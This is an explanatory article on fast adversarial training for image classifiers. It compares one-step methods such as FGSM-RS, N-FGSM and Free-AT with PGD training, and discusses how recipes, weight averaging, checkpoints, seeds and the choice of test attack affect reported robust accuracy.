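# Comparing fast adversarial training methods fairly across attack budgets and random seeds

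## What do robust and clean accuracy measure, and which training methods are compared?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the right label even when someone has made small changes to the image to make it fail. Shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for most people to notice, can turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. During adversarial training, the attack alters every batch of training images, and the network learns from the altered batch.

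A strong attack takes many steps, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Fast adversarial training cuts the attack to a single step. Researchers have proposed many such methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods, all reimplemented in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the three strongest one-step methods finished within 0.21 percentage points of one another. A gap of that size can come from the method or from how the experimenter trained the network, attacked it and chose which copy of it to test.

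### The attack budget and the two accuracies

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a label. Its weights, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A perturbation δ is an array of changes, one for each pixel value, that the attacker adds to x. The attack budget ε limits the size of each change. Papers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and call it the l-infinity threat model. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most code rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, so the common budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels in either direction. The attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget.

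Adversarial training tries to solve a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ, and the loss L is large when the network assigns that label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep this worst-case loss low. Finding the exact inner maximum is intractable in general, so every practical method approximates it, and the methods differ largely in how they do so.

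Two formulas then score the trained network on n test images, where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy under attack A = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ], with ‖A(xᵢ)‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose a network correctly labels nine of the ten images in a test set, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 changes the label of two of those nine, and robust accuracy is 70%. A fifty-step attack with the same budget changes those two and three more, and robust accuracy is 40%, even though the network and the test images are the same. The tenth image, which was misclassified from the start, counts as wrong in all three figures because the budget also allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged. Evaluators often run an attack several times from different random starting points and count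 an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run. PGD-50-10, for instance, means fifty steps and ten such restarts.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction. *Make Some Noise*, by De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, defines a classifier as robust at an image if it meets the second condition alone, so a classifier can be robust at an image it misclassifies. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. For example, the robust error of 51.4% that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) report in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* corresponds to a robust accuracy of 48.6%.

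Any attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy under worst-case perturbations. The gap between the two can be computed for very small networks. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a small network with a one-step attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed its exact robust accuracy by integer programming. At ε = 0.1 it was 96.8%, compared with 97.53% measured under a strong multi-step attack. The exact calculation is too slow for networks of the size that CIFAR-10 needs, so only the accuracy measured under attack is available for them.

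Clean and robust accuracy can also rank methods in opposite orders. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the one-step method SSAT had higher clean accuracy than the one-step method LIET (84.80% versus 80.68%) but lower robust accuracy (38.33% versus 49.99%) under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is the usual final test.

### How the training methods build their perturbations

FGSM training, the oldest of the methods, goes back to work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014. FGSM stands for fast gradient sign method, and each batch goes through three operations:

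1. Run the clean images forward through the network and the loss backward, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
2. Set δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).
3. Run x + δ forward and backward, and update the weights with the resulting gradient.

The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the full budget. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this single step would solve the inner maximisation exactly. The more the loss curves within the budget, the further the step can land from the worst case.

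Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. PGD training starts δ at zero or at a random point and repeats this update K times:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The clip function sets any value beyond ±ε to the nearest limit, and α is the step size. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 in their CIFAR-10 runs. Only the last δ is used in the weight update.

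Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that the backward pass for the weights can also compute the pixel gradient with almost no extra computation. Their method, Free-AT, computes both gradients at x + δ in one pass, then updates the weights with one and the perturbation with the other: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L), −ε, ε). Each pass gives only one attack step, so Free-AT replays each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs (full passes through the training set) by m to keep the total computation constant. Each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one. A larger m trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from m = 2 to m = 8 lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 85.96% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 33.92% to 46.82%.

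A perturbation computed for other images is an odd place to start from, and Wong and colleagues suspected that its content hardly mattered so long as it was not zero. They went back to FGSM and gave it a random start. The result is FGSM-RS, which some papers write as RS-FGSM:

1. Draw η uniformly from [−ε, ε], separately for each pixel.
2. Compute the pixel gradient at x + η.
3. Set δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)), −ε, ε), with α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual budget.
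4. Update the weights on x + δ.

This small change made one-step training comparable with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that FGSM-RS still fails at larger budgets and changed two things. Their N-FGSM draws the noise from a wider range, [−k, k] with k = 2ε by default, and does not clip:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y))

They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the training image made before the attack, with no budget of its own. The attack then uses its full ε around the noisy image, and the total change from the original image can reach 3ε.

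### One pixel, step by step

If a pixel has value 100 and the budget is 8, both in units of 1/255, FGSM moves the pixel to 108 when the gradient is positive. A step of 10 from the original value would reach 110, and clipping to the budget would bring it back to 108.

In FGSM-RS with α = 10, the final perturbation depends on the random start η. If η = +5, the step leads to +15 and clipping reduces this to +8, so the pixel moves only three units instead of ten. If η = −5, the step leads to +5, which is within the budget and needs no clipping. Starts above η = −2, which make up 62.5% of the range, end at exactly +8, and the others end between +2 and +8. The network therefore trains on a mixture of pixels at the edge of the budget and pixels short of it.

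With α = 16, twice the budget, even a pixel that starts at −8 moves to +8. Every pixel therefore ends at the edge of the budget, and the result differs from plain FGSM only because the gradient is taken at the random start. Wong and colleagues saw training fail both with a zero start and with α = 2ε, and conjectured that the training perturbations have to cover the whole budget, including its interior.

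N-FGSM starts each pixel's perturbation between −16 and +16 and adds a gradient step of 8, so the perturbation ends between −8 and +24. Clipping it to ±8 would cut the gradient step's average contribution from eight units to four and make the perturbation look more like plain noise. De Jorge and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained networks, along with a drop in robust accuracy that grew with the noise. Their result also counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier explanation that a random start helps by making perturbations smaller on average. N-FGSM's perturbations are larger than those of FGSM-RS, yet its training was more stable.

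The altered pixels must also stay within the range the image format allows, so a pixel at 250 cannot rise to 258. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), for example, projects the altered image back into this range before training on it.

### What each method costs

The natural unit of cost is the forward-backward pass: one run of a batch through the network and one run back to compute gradients.

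| Method | Start of the perturbation | Step size | Clipping to ±ε | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | none | none | 1 |
| FGSM | zero | ε | not needed | 2 |
| FGSM-RS | uniform within ±ε | 1.25ε | once, after the step | 2 |
| N-FGSM | uniform within ±2ε | ε | none | 2 |
| Free-AT | left over from the last update | ε | after every step | 1 |
| PGD training, K steps | zero or random | small, such as 2/255 | after every step | K + 1 |

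Wong and colleagues' timings agree with the count. On the same graphics card, an epoch took 13.08 seconds for Free-AT, 25.36 for FGSM-RS and 104.94 for PGD training with seven steps, a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 8. Free-AT is the fastest per epoch but needs more epochs. To get comparable results on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues trained it for 96 epochs and the other one-step methods for 30, which comes to 96 units of work for Free-AT and 60 for FGSM-RS or N-FGSM.

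Most of the remaining methods in the benchmark keep a one-step attack and change its starting point or add a term to the loss. FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information saved earlier in training. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes the network to misclassify many images. GradAlign penalises disagreement between the pixel gradients at neighbouring points. This requires a second derivative, so GradAlign takes roughly three times as long as FGSM. Pan and Yao timed GradAlign at 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10 and FGSM at 1,996. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, and LIET removes label information during training.

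### Two kinds of overfitting

One-step training has a characteristic failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under a multi-step attack drops suddenly to near zero, while accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high. Teymourian and colleagues point out that accuracy under the one-step attack may even rise above clean accuracy. An attack that found the worst case could not raise accuracy, so this is a sign that the one-step attack has started to make images easier to classify.

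In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the drop took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the drop. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and unexpectedly high at 6/255, which fits the conjecture that the network had adapted to perturbations of one size and was still weak against smaller ones.

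Pan classifies a run as collapsed if, in its training log, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. Anyone with the log can repeat this test, but its thresholds suit CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the best method in the benchmark reached only 26.75% under the same attack. Its accuracy could not fall by 30 points, so the test would need a relative threshold on that dataset.

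Robust overfitting is slower and also affects multi-step training. Rice and colleagues trained with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, the size of the weight updates, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped shortly after the first cut, then fell about eight points over the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on training images kept improving.

The two curves therefore differ in three ways. Robust accuracy drops suddenly in catastrophic overfitting but declines gradually in robust overfitting. A collapsed network also fails on its own training images once the attack takes more steps, whereas robust overfitting does not show up on the training set. Finally, robust overfitting lowers accuracy under the attack used in training, which is the only attack a collapsed network still withstands. The same method can suffer from either problem. When Rice and colleagues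 ran FGSM-RS on the long schedule, it collapsed with the recommended step of 10/255 but showed robust overfitting instead with a step of 7/255.

### Checkpoints, seeds, averaged weights and masked gradients

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. The last checkpoint holds the weights at the end of the run. The best checkpoint has the highest robust accuracy on the test set, so the experimenter uses the test images to choose it. The validation-selected checkpoint has the highest robust accuracy on images held out from the training set. Pan and Yao use the validation-selected checkpoint, with 1,000 held-out images for CIFAR-10.

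A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices: the initial weights, the order of the data and the starting points of the attacks. The same seed reproduces those choices only if the code is identical. Pan found that adding measurements to a run disturbed the stream of random numbers and changed which seeds led to collapse.

Weight averaging means testing a running average of the weights in place of the latest ones. After each batch the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

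w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

At this rate the average covers about the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs of CIFAR-10 at the benchmark's batch size. The averaged weights can therefore stay robust for some time after the latest weights have collapsed, and anyone who logs only one set may miss what happened to the other. The averaged network may also need new statistics for its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. In Pan's analysis, the averaged weights scored at chance level with the old statistics.

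Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to perturbations that would fool the network, although such perturbations exist. The network then looks robust under a weak attack but fails under a stronger one. During the collapse Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network.

### What a reported number depends on

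LIET's 49.99% on CIFAR-10 depends on five choices the experimenter made as well as on LIET itself. The table lists Pan and Yao's settings, with the attack budget Pan states for the same protocol.

| Choice | What it covers | Setting behind the 49.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | network, data, length of training, learning rates, averaging | ResNet-18, no outside data, 100 epochs, one-cycle learning rate, label smoothing of 0.4, averaged weights |
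| Attack | the procedure that searches for perturbations at test time | AutoAttack |
| Budget | ε in training and in testing | 8/255 for both |
| Checkpoint | which saved weights go to the final test | highest ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images |
| Seed | which random runs enter the average | seeds 0, 1 and 2, reported as a mean |

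## What must be held equal besides the training method?

One-step training earned its reputation in a comparison that held very little equal. Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) reached 46.06% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10, just above the 45.80% that Madry and colleagues had published in 2017 for PGD training with seven steps (PGD-7). They concluded that it was as effective as PGD training. But Madry and colleagues had used a different network and tested it with a weaker attack of twenty steps and no restarts.

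The weaker attack favoured PGD-7, since attacks with more steps and restarts generally find more errors, but the older training recipe lowered its accuracy by more than the weaker attack raised it. When Wong and colleagues retrained PGD-7 with their own network and a faster schedule, it reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD-50-10, 4.63 points above FGSM-RS.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
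|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, fast schedule | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| PGD-7, as published | 205 | 87.30% | 45.80% (weaker attack) | 4,965.71 |

The fast schedule uses two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train models quickly. The learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls, and much of the arithmetic runs at half precision. Even with this schedule, the comparison is not fully equal, because PGD-7 trained for ten more epochs than FGSM-RS.

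The retrained row also shows that most of the speedup came from the new recipe and network. FGSM-RS took about 1/400 of the time of the published PGD-7 recipe. With the new recipe and network, PGD-7 became 72 times faster, so switching to FGSM-RS contributed only the remaining factor of 5.7, and part of that came from its shorter run.

Wong and colleagues had better support for a narrower claim, that one-step training with FGSM-RS reaches 45% robust accuracy nearly three times as fast as PGD-7 or Free-AT. In the shortest runs that reached this accuracy, FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs and 6.34 minutes, PGD-7 needed 10 epochs and 17.49 minutes, and Free-AT needed 80 epochs and 17.44 minutes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy was also similar, at 88.77% for the one-step method and 89.90% for PGD. On ImageNet, they compared FGSM-RS only with Free-AT. At a budget of 2/255, both methods reached about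 43% robust accuracy. FGSM-RS took less than a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao designed the FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026, to remove such differences. They object in particular to public leaderboards such as RobustBench, which ranks networks by AutoAttack accuracy but lets each entrant choose the network, training schedule and data. Some leading entrants train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so a high rank is weak evidence of a better training algorithm.

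In the benchmark, every method trains the same network on a given dataset. This is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny-ImageNet. No method may use images from outside the original training set. All methods also share a codebase, which removes small implementation differences that can affect results. In the workflow on Pan and Yao's project homepage, each run loads one file of settings common to all methods and a second file for the method under test.

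The common settings are 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each update. Training images are randomly cropped and flipped horizontally. The benchmark also applies label smoothing with a strength of 0.4, which lowers the target probability for the true class to about 0.6 and divides the rest among the other classes.

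For each of three seeds, Pan and Yao use validation to select a checkpoint, then attack it with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, with AutoAttack, and with CR Attack, which they developed with colleagues. They also record total training time and peak GPU memory. The CIFAR-10 results cover nineteen fast methods and two versions of PGD training, PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA (with weight averaging).

Their main finding is that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass the robustness of PGD training with much less computation. The AutoAttack scores show how much this depends on which version of PGD training they are compared with. FGSM-RS-CS in the table is FGSM-RS with an added term that keeps the loss from changing abruptly during training.

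| AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% |

Fifteen of the nineteen fast methods beat plain PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, although Free-AT does so by only 0.01 points. None of them beats PGD-AT-WA on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads PGD-AT-WA by 0.11 points, less than PGD-AT-WA's standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds.

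### Which version of PGD training is the fair reference?

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods. If so, PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA should be the same method, yet their scores on CIFAR-10 differ by 6.16 points. At least one of the two scores must come from a setup that differs from the common one.

Peak memory use suggests that every method except plain PGD-AT used weight averaging, which would make PGD-AT-WA the fair reference. Averaging stores an extra copy of the weights on the graphics card. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT peaked at 1.30 GB and PGD-AT-WA at 1.39 GB, a difference about the size of two copies of a ResNet-18. Plain FGSM, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM also peaked at 1.39 GB, although they have nothing else to store between updates. PGD's extra steps don't raise the peak because they run one after another. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-AT used 4.47 GB and the other four methods used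 4.56 GB. Memory use is only indirect evidence, and the training code would settle the question.

Results from other groups give a second reason to set the 44.33% aside. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the same batch size and weight decay, and their PGD training reached 48.33% under AutoAttack. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), which compares more than ten methods, reports 48.93%. Neither paper lists weight averaging for its PGD training. The 44.33% would therefore be unusually low for PGD training even if the benchmark's one-step methods had not used averaging. Other parts of the recipe, perhaps the learning-rate schedule or the heavy label smoothing, may work poorly for PGD training without weight averaging.

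Fast methods still match the stronger reference but mostly do not surpass it. LIET came within half a point of PGD-AT-WA on CIFAR-10 and took 37% as long. FGSM-PGI also matched PGD training in the other two studies, with 48.41% against 48.33% in You and Lee's runs and 49.00% against 48.93% in the 2023 comparison.

TRADES, a ten-step method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together, is stronger than PGD training. It reached 50.16% in You and Lee's tests, ahead of every one-step method they tested. The FastAT Benchmark does not include TRADES.

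### Weight averaging helps some methods more than others

Applying averaging to every method may still favor some of them, because it does not add about the same amount to every score. Pan and Yao disagree, arguing that averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method receives them. If averaging is the only difference between the benchmark's two rows for PGD training, it adds 6.16 points on CIFAR-10, 5.46 on CIFAR-100 and 2.73 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also adds about 1% to the training time and lowers clean accuracy by three points.

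For one-step methods the gain can be close to zero. In the 2023 comparison, ordinary averaging raised FGSM-PGI from 49.00% to 49.08%. It did not help FGSM-RS, because FGSM-RS collapsed and the averaged weights collapsed with it. The explanation given there is that the average includes every update, even those computed from poor adversarial examples. The proposed remedy, auto weight averaging, updates the average only when the network's accuracy on a batch's adversarial images is more than a set fraction of its accuracy on the clean ones. The main experiments set this fraction to 0.82.

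The same work shows how averaging can decide a ranking. Its method, FGSM-LAW, combines a new regularisation term with auto weight averaging and Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out part of each training image. FGSM-LAW reached 49.22% under AutoAttack, 0.22 points above FGSM-PGI. With the regularisation term alone, it reached 48.05%, nearly a point below FGSM-PGI. When FGSM-PGI was also given auto weight averaging, it reached 49.56%, ahead of FGSM-LAW. FGSM-LAW's published lead therefore came from averaging and augmentation, which FGSM-PGI could also use.

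Such techniques also interact. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation raises robust accuracy significantly when combined with weight averaging, although earlier work had found little benefit from augmentation. An experimenter who tests the two techniques separately could miss most of the gain.

Weight averaging is sometimes part of the method under test. Pan monitors robust accuracy on held-out images during training and, when it drops, resets the network to its averaged weights. This removed catastrophic overfitting in every run and gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy among fast methods on all three benchmark datasets. On CIFAR-100 it also beat the multi-step reference with about half the computation. Removing averaging to equalise the recipe would disable this method, so the fair approach is to give averaging to its competitors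 as well.

### Passes, seconds and memory

The number of forward-backward passes does not depend on the hardware, but it leaves out work such as computing the second derivative in GradAlign. Training time in seconds includes that work, but it also depends on the speed of the graphics card and the quality of the code. The table gives training time on CIFAR-10 as a multiple of the time for FGSM-RS in the same study.

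| Study | FGSM-PGI | NuAT | GradAlign | Free-AT | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| You and Lee | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Free-AT varies the most, with a training time relative to FGSM-RS that is twelve times as high in one study as in another. The number of replays probably explains much of this. In the 2023 comparison, Free-AT runs each batch eight times. If the number of epochs stays the same, Free-AT makes eight passes per batch and FGSM-RS makes two, a ratio of 4, close to the measured 4.2. Dividing the epochs by the number of replays, as Shafahi and colleagues intended, would lower the ratio to 0.5.

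It is also uncertain whether GradAlign belongs among the fast methods. In You and Lee's runs, it took 3.02 hours, longer than the 2.34 hours for ten-step PGD training. In the benchmark, it was faster than PGD training on CIFAR-10 but slower on Tiny-ImageNet, where it took 35,944 seconds compared with 28,575 for PGD training.

A method that trains quickly can still require too much memory to use. FGSM-PGI and LIET took almost the same time on Tiny-ImageNet, but FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB and LIET 4.61 GB. FGSM-PGI stores earlier perturbations for the training images, so its memory use grows with the number of images and their size. Storing one perturbation for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images takes about 4.9 GB at four bytes per value, compared with 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10.

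### The time-accuracy frontier

Pan and Yao combine time and robustness in a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS-CS is on it as the fastest method, reaching 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,824 seconds. LIET is on it because it is 1.35 points more robust than FGSM-RS-CS, though it takes 781 seconds longer. FGSM-PGI is not on it because LIET is 41 seconds faster and 0.10 points more robust.

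The other frontier methods are FGSM-UAP, NuAT and PGD-AT-WA. PGD-AT-WA scores 0.39 points higher than NuAT but takes 2.4 times as long to train. If the comparison included plain PGD-AT but not PGD-AT-WA, the frontier would end at NuAT and multi-step training would seem to have no use.

A method can miss the frontier by less than the variation between seeds. FGSM-PGI's 0.10-point deficit is smaller than LIET's standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, so another three runs could put it on the frontier. The frontier also leaves out clean accuracy. GAT, which adds a term to the loss to guide its one-step attack, is off the frontier at 49.15% robust accuracy, but it classifies 85.10% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.68% for LIET. Many users would accept 0.84 points less robustness for 4.42 points more clean accuracy.

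Training every method for a fixed 100 epochs also limits the comparison, because it measures each method at only one training length, and a shorter or longer run would give a different result. Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 needed fewer epochs than FGSM-RS to reach 45% robust accuracy, so equal epochs may give PGD training more time than it needs for a given level of robustness. A fuller comparison would train each method for several different numbers of epochs and plot its robustness against epochs.

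### One recipe for all, or one for each method?

A shared recipe prevents a common kind of unfairness, in which researchers tune their own method carefully but run older ones with the settings that came with the code. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to hide the gain from a new method.

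But a training recipe that suits one method can work poorly for another. Wong and colleagues trained Free-AT on ImageNet with the schedule they had built for FGSM-RS. At a budget of 4/255, it reached 22.18% accuracy under their attack, and 27.08% after they doubled the epochs to equalise computation. With its own, longer schedule, Free-AT reached 31.08%. They warned that they had not tuned the fast schedule for Free-AT and that more epochs might close the gap. The first two results are useful only if Free-AT has to use the FGSM-RS schedule.

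The learning-rate schedule can determine whether a method works at all. In the 2023 comparison, FGSM-RS scored 0.00% under AutoAttack after 110 epochs with a learning rate that dropped in steps near the end. With a cyclic schedule, in a run less than a third as long, it scored 42.92%, four points behind PGD training.

The following AutoAttack scores are all for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they come from three comparisons that set the training recipe differently. Pan and Yao use one recipe for every method. The comparison by You and Lee uses the same schedule for every method but takes each method's own settings from the paper that introduced it. The 2023 comparison uses the training settings of the original works.

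| Study | PGD training | FGSM-PGI | NuAT | GAT | GradAlign | Free-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | 50.49% (averaged) | 49.89% | 50.10% | 49.15% | 47.99% | 44.34% |
| You and Lee | 48.33% | 48.41% | 47.70% | 47.96% | 45.75% | 41.38% |
| *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* | 48.93% | 49.00% | 48.70% | 46.56% | 42.63% | 41.17% |

The large gaps are consistent, with Free-AT last in every row and GradAlign second to last. The order at the top changes, as NuAT leads the one-step methods in the benchmark but falls behind both FGSM-PGI and GAT in You and Lee's runs. The studies also differ in which checkpoint they test, so the recipe may not be the only cause. Still, a lead of 0.2 points in one of these rows is poor evidence that a method would lead under another recipe.

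The choice of network has a similar effect. FGSM-SDI, which trains a second network to generate starting perturbations, trailed FGSM-PGI by 1.09 points on a ResNet-18 in the 2023 comparison but led by 1.06 points on WideResNet34-10, a much larger network. PGD training was level with FGSM-PGI on the small network and 1.56 points ahead on the large one. Fixing the architecture therefore makes a comparison fair only for that architecture. Networks with the same name can also differ, since the "ResNet-18" in NuAT's original code has an extra activation layer in each block.

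A workable compromise is to hold the tuning procedure equal and let the settings differ. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues gave each method the highest maximum learning rate at which training did not diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 and 0.04 for Free-AT. Other settings can be tuned in the same spirit if each method gets the same number of trial runs, scored on held-out images. This takes more training runs than using a single recipe, and a method with many settings may need more trials than one with few. Tuned results are the better guide for choosing a method to deploy, because nobody has to deploy a method with badly chosen settings. A shared recipe gives a cleaner test of whether a new loss term has any effect, provided the conclusion holds under a second recipe.

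Who chooses the recipe also matters. Pan and Yao helped develop four of the nineteen fast methods they rank: FGSM-UAP, its two variants, and LIET, which they introduced with two colleagues in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. LIET has the highest AutoAttack score of any fast method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. That alone does not show bias, and they rank NuAT above LIET on CIFAR-10. But researchers know their own methods best and can set them up well without extra effort, and their benchmark paper does not describe how Pan and Yao chose the settings specific to each method. You and Lee's runs provide a partial outside check, with FGSM-UAP ranking below FGSM-PGI as it does in the benchmark, but they did not test LIET.

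## Which attack should be used to measure robust accuracy?

The choice of test attack can decide which of two methods looks more robust, even when the training recipe is fixed. In the FastAT Benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, the one-step method SSAT scores 5.15 points higher than plain PGD training under a fifty-step PGD attack, but 6.00 points lower under AutoAttack. Both tests use the same networks and budget.

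### Every attack gives an upper bound

For a test image x with label y, let r(x) equal 1 if the network answers y for every perturbation within the budget, and 0 otherwise. True robust accuracy is the average of r(x) over the test set. If r(x) = 1, the network also classifies x + A(x) correctly for any attack A. For every image, therefore,

1[f(x + A(x)) = y] ≥ r(x)

and the measured average cannot fall below the true one. The excess is the share of images that the attack could have broken but did not.

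The lowest accuracy measured under any attack that respects the budget is the closest estimate of the model's true robust accuracy. Evaluators can combine several attacks by counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Averaging the attacks' scores would give a worse estimate than the strongest attack alone.

The excess also enters every comparison between methods:

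measured lead = true lead + (excess of method 1 − excess of method 2)

An attack can rank networks wrongly if it misses many more images on one network than on another, but not if it misses the same share on every network. No fast calculation can detect when the ranking is wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but it is often far below the true value.

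### Why one-step training needs a strong test

One-step training lowers a network's loss at a single perturbation, computed from one gradient. That loss can be low because the network is robust or because its gradients are masked, and we cannot distinguish the two using a test attack that resembles the training attack.

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) tracked the difference between a network's outputs on FGSM images and on PGD images. This difference stayed stable during PGD training but grew rapidly during FGSM training once catastrophic overfitting began. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a similar test, which treats a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under stronger attacks such as AutoAttack as a sign of masking.

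Pan recorded the onset of masking batch by batch during plain FGSM training, measuring, among other things, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. This cosine is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed only after that. Anyone monitoring the run with PGD-3 would instead have seen accuracy rise sharply to 86%.

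Pan attributes this to gradient masking. The network can widen the gap between its score for the correct class and its other scores without changing any prediction on clean images. This makes the loss almost flat around the image, so a short attack stalls, but a longer one can still change the predicted label. Pan only sketches this argument and does not prove it for full-sized networks. The short attack is also limited because three steps of 2/255 move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting point, which is less than the budget of 8/255, whereas ten steps can move it from one edge of the budget to the other.

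Even with 50 steps, PGD can overstate the robustness of a collapsed network. When Pan trained a new method without its reset to averaged weights, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. They scored 25.62% and 24.61% under PGD-50, which could be mistaken for weak but real robustness, and 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack. The two surviving runs scored about 55% under PGD-50 and 50.67% on average under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack therefore lowered the scores of the collapsed runs by at least 17 points and those of the surviving runs by about 4.

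### What more steps and restarts add

PGD-50-10 takes 500 gradient steps per image, compared with ten for PGD-10. Its step size is usually 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Restarts help because an attack can get stuck at a perturbation that no small step improves, and another start may lead to a different one.

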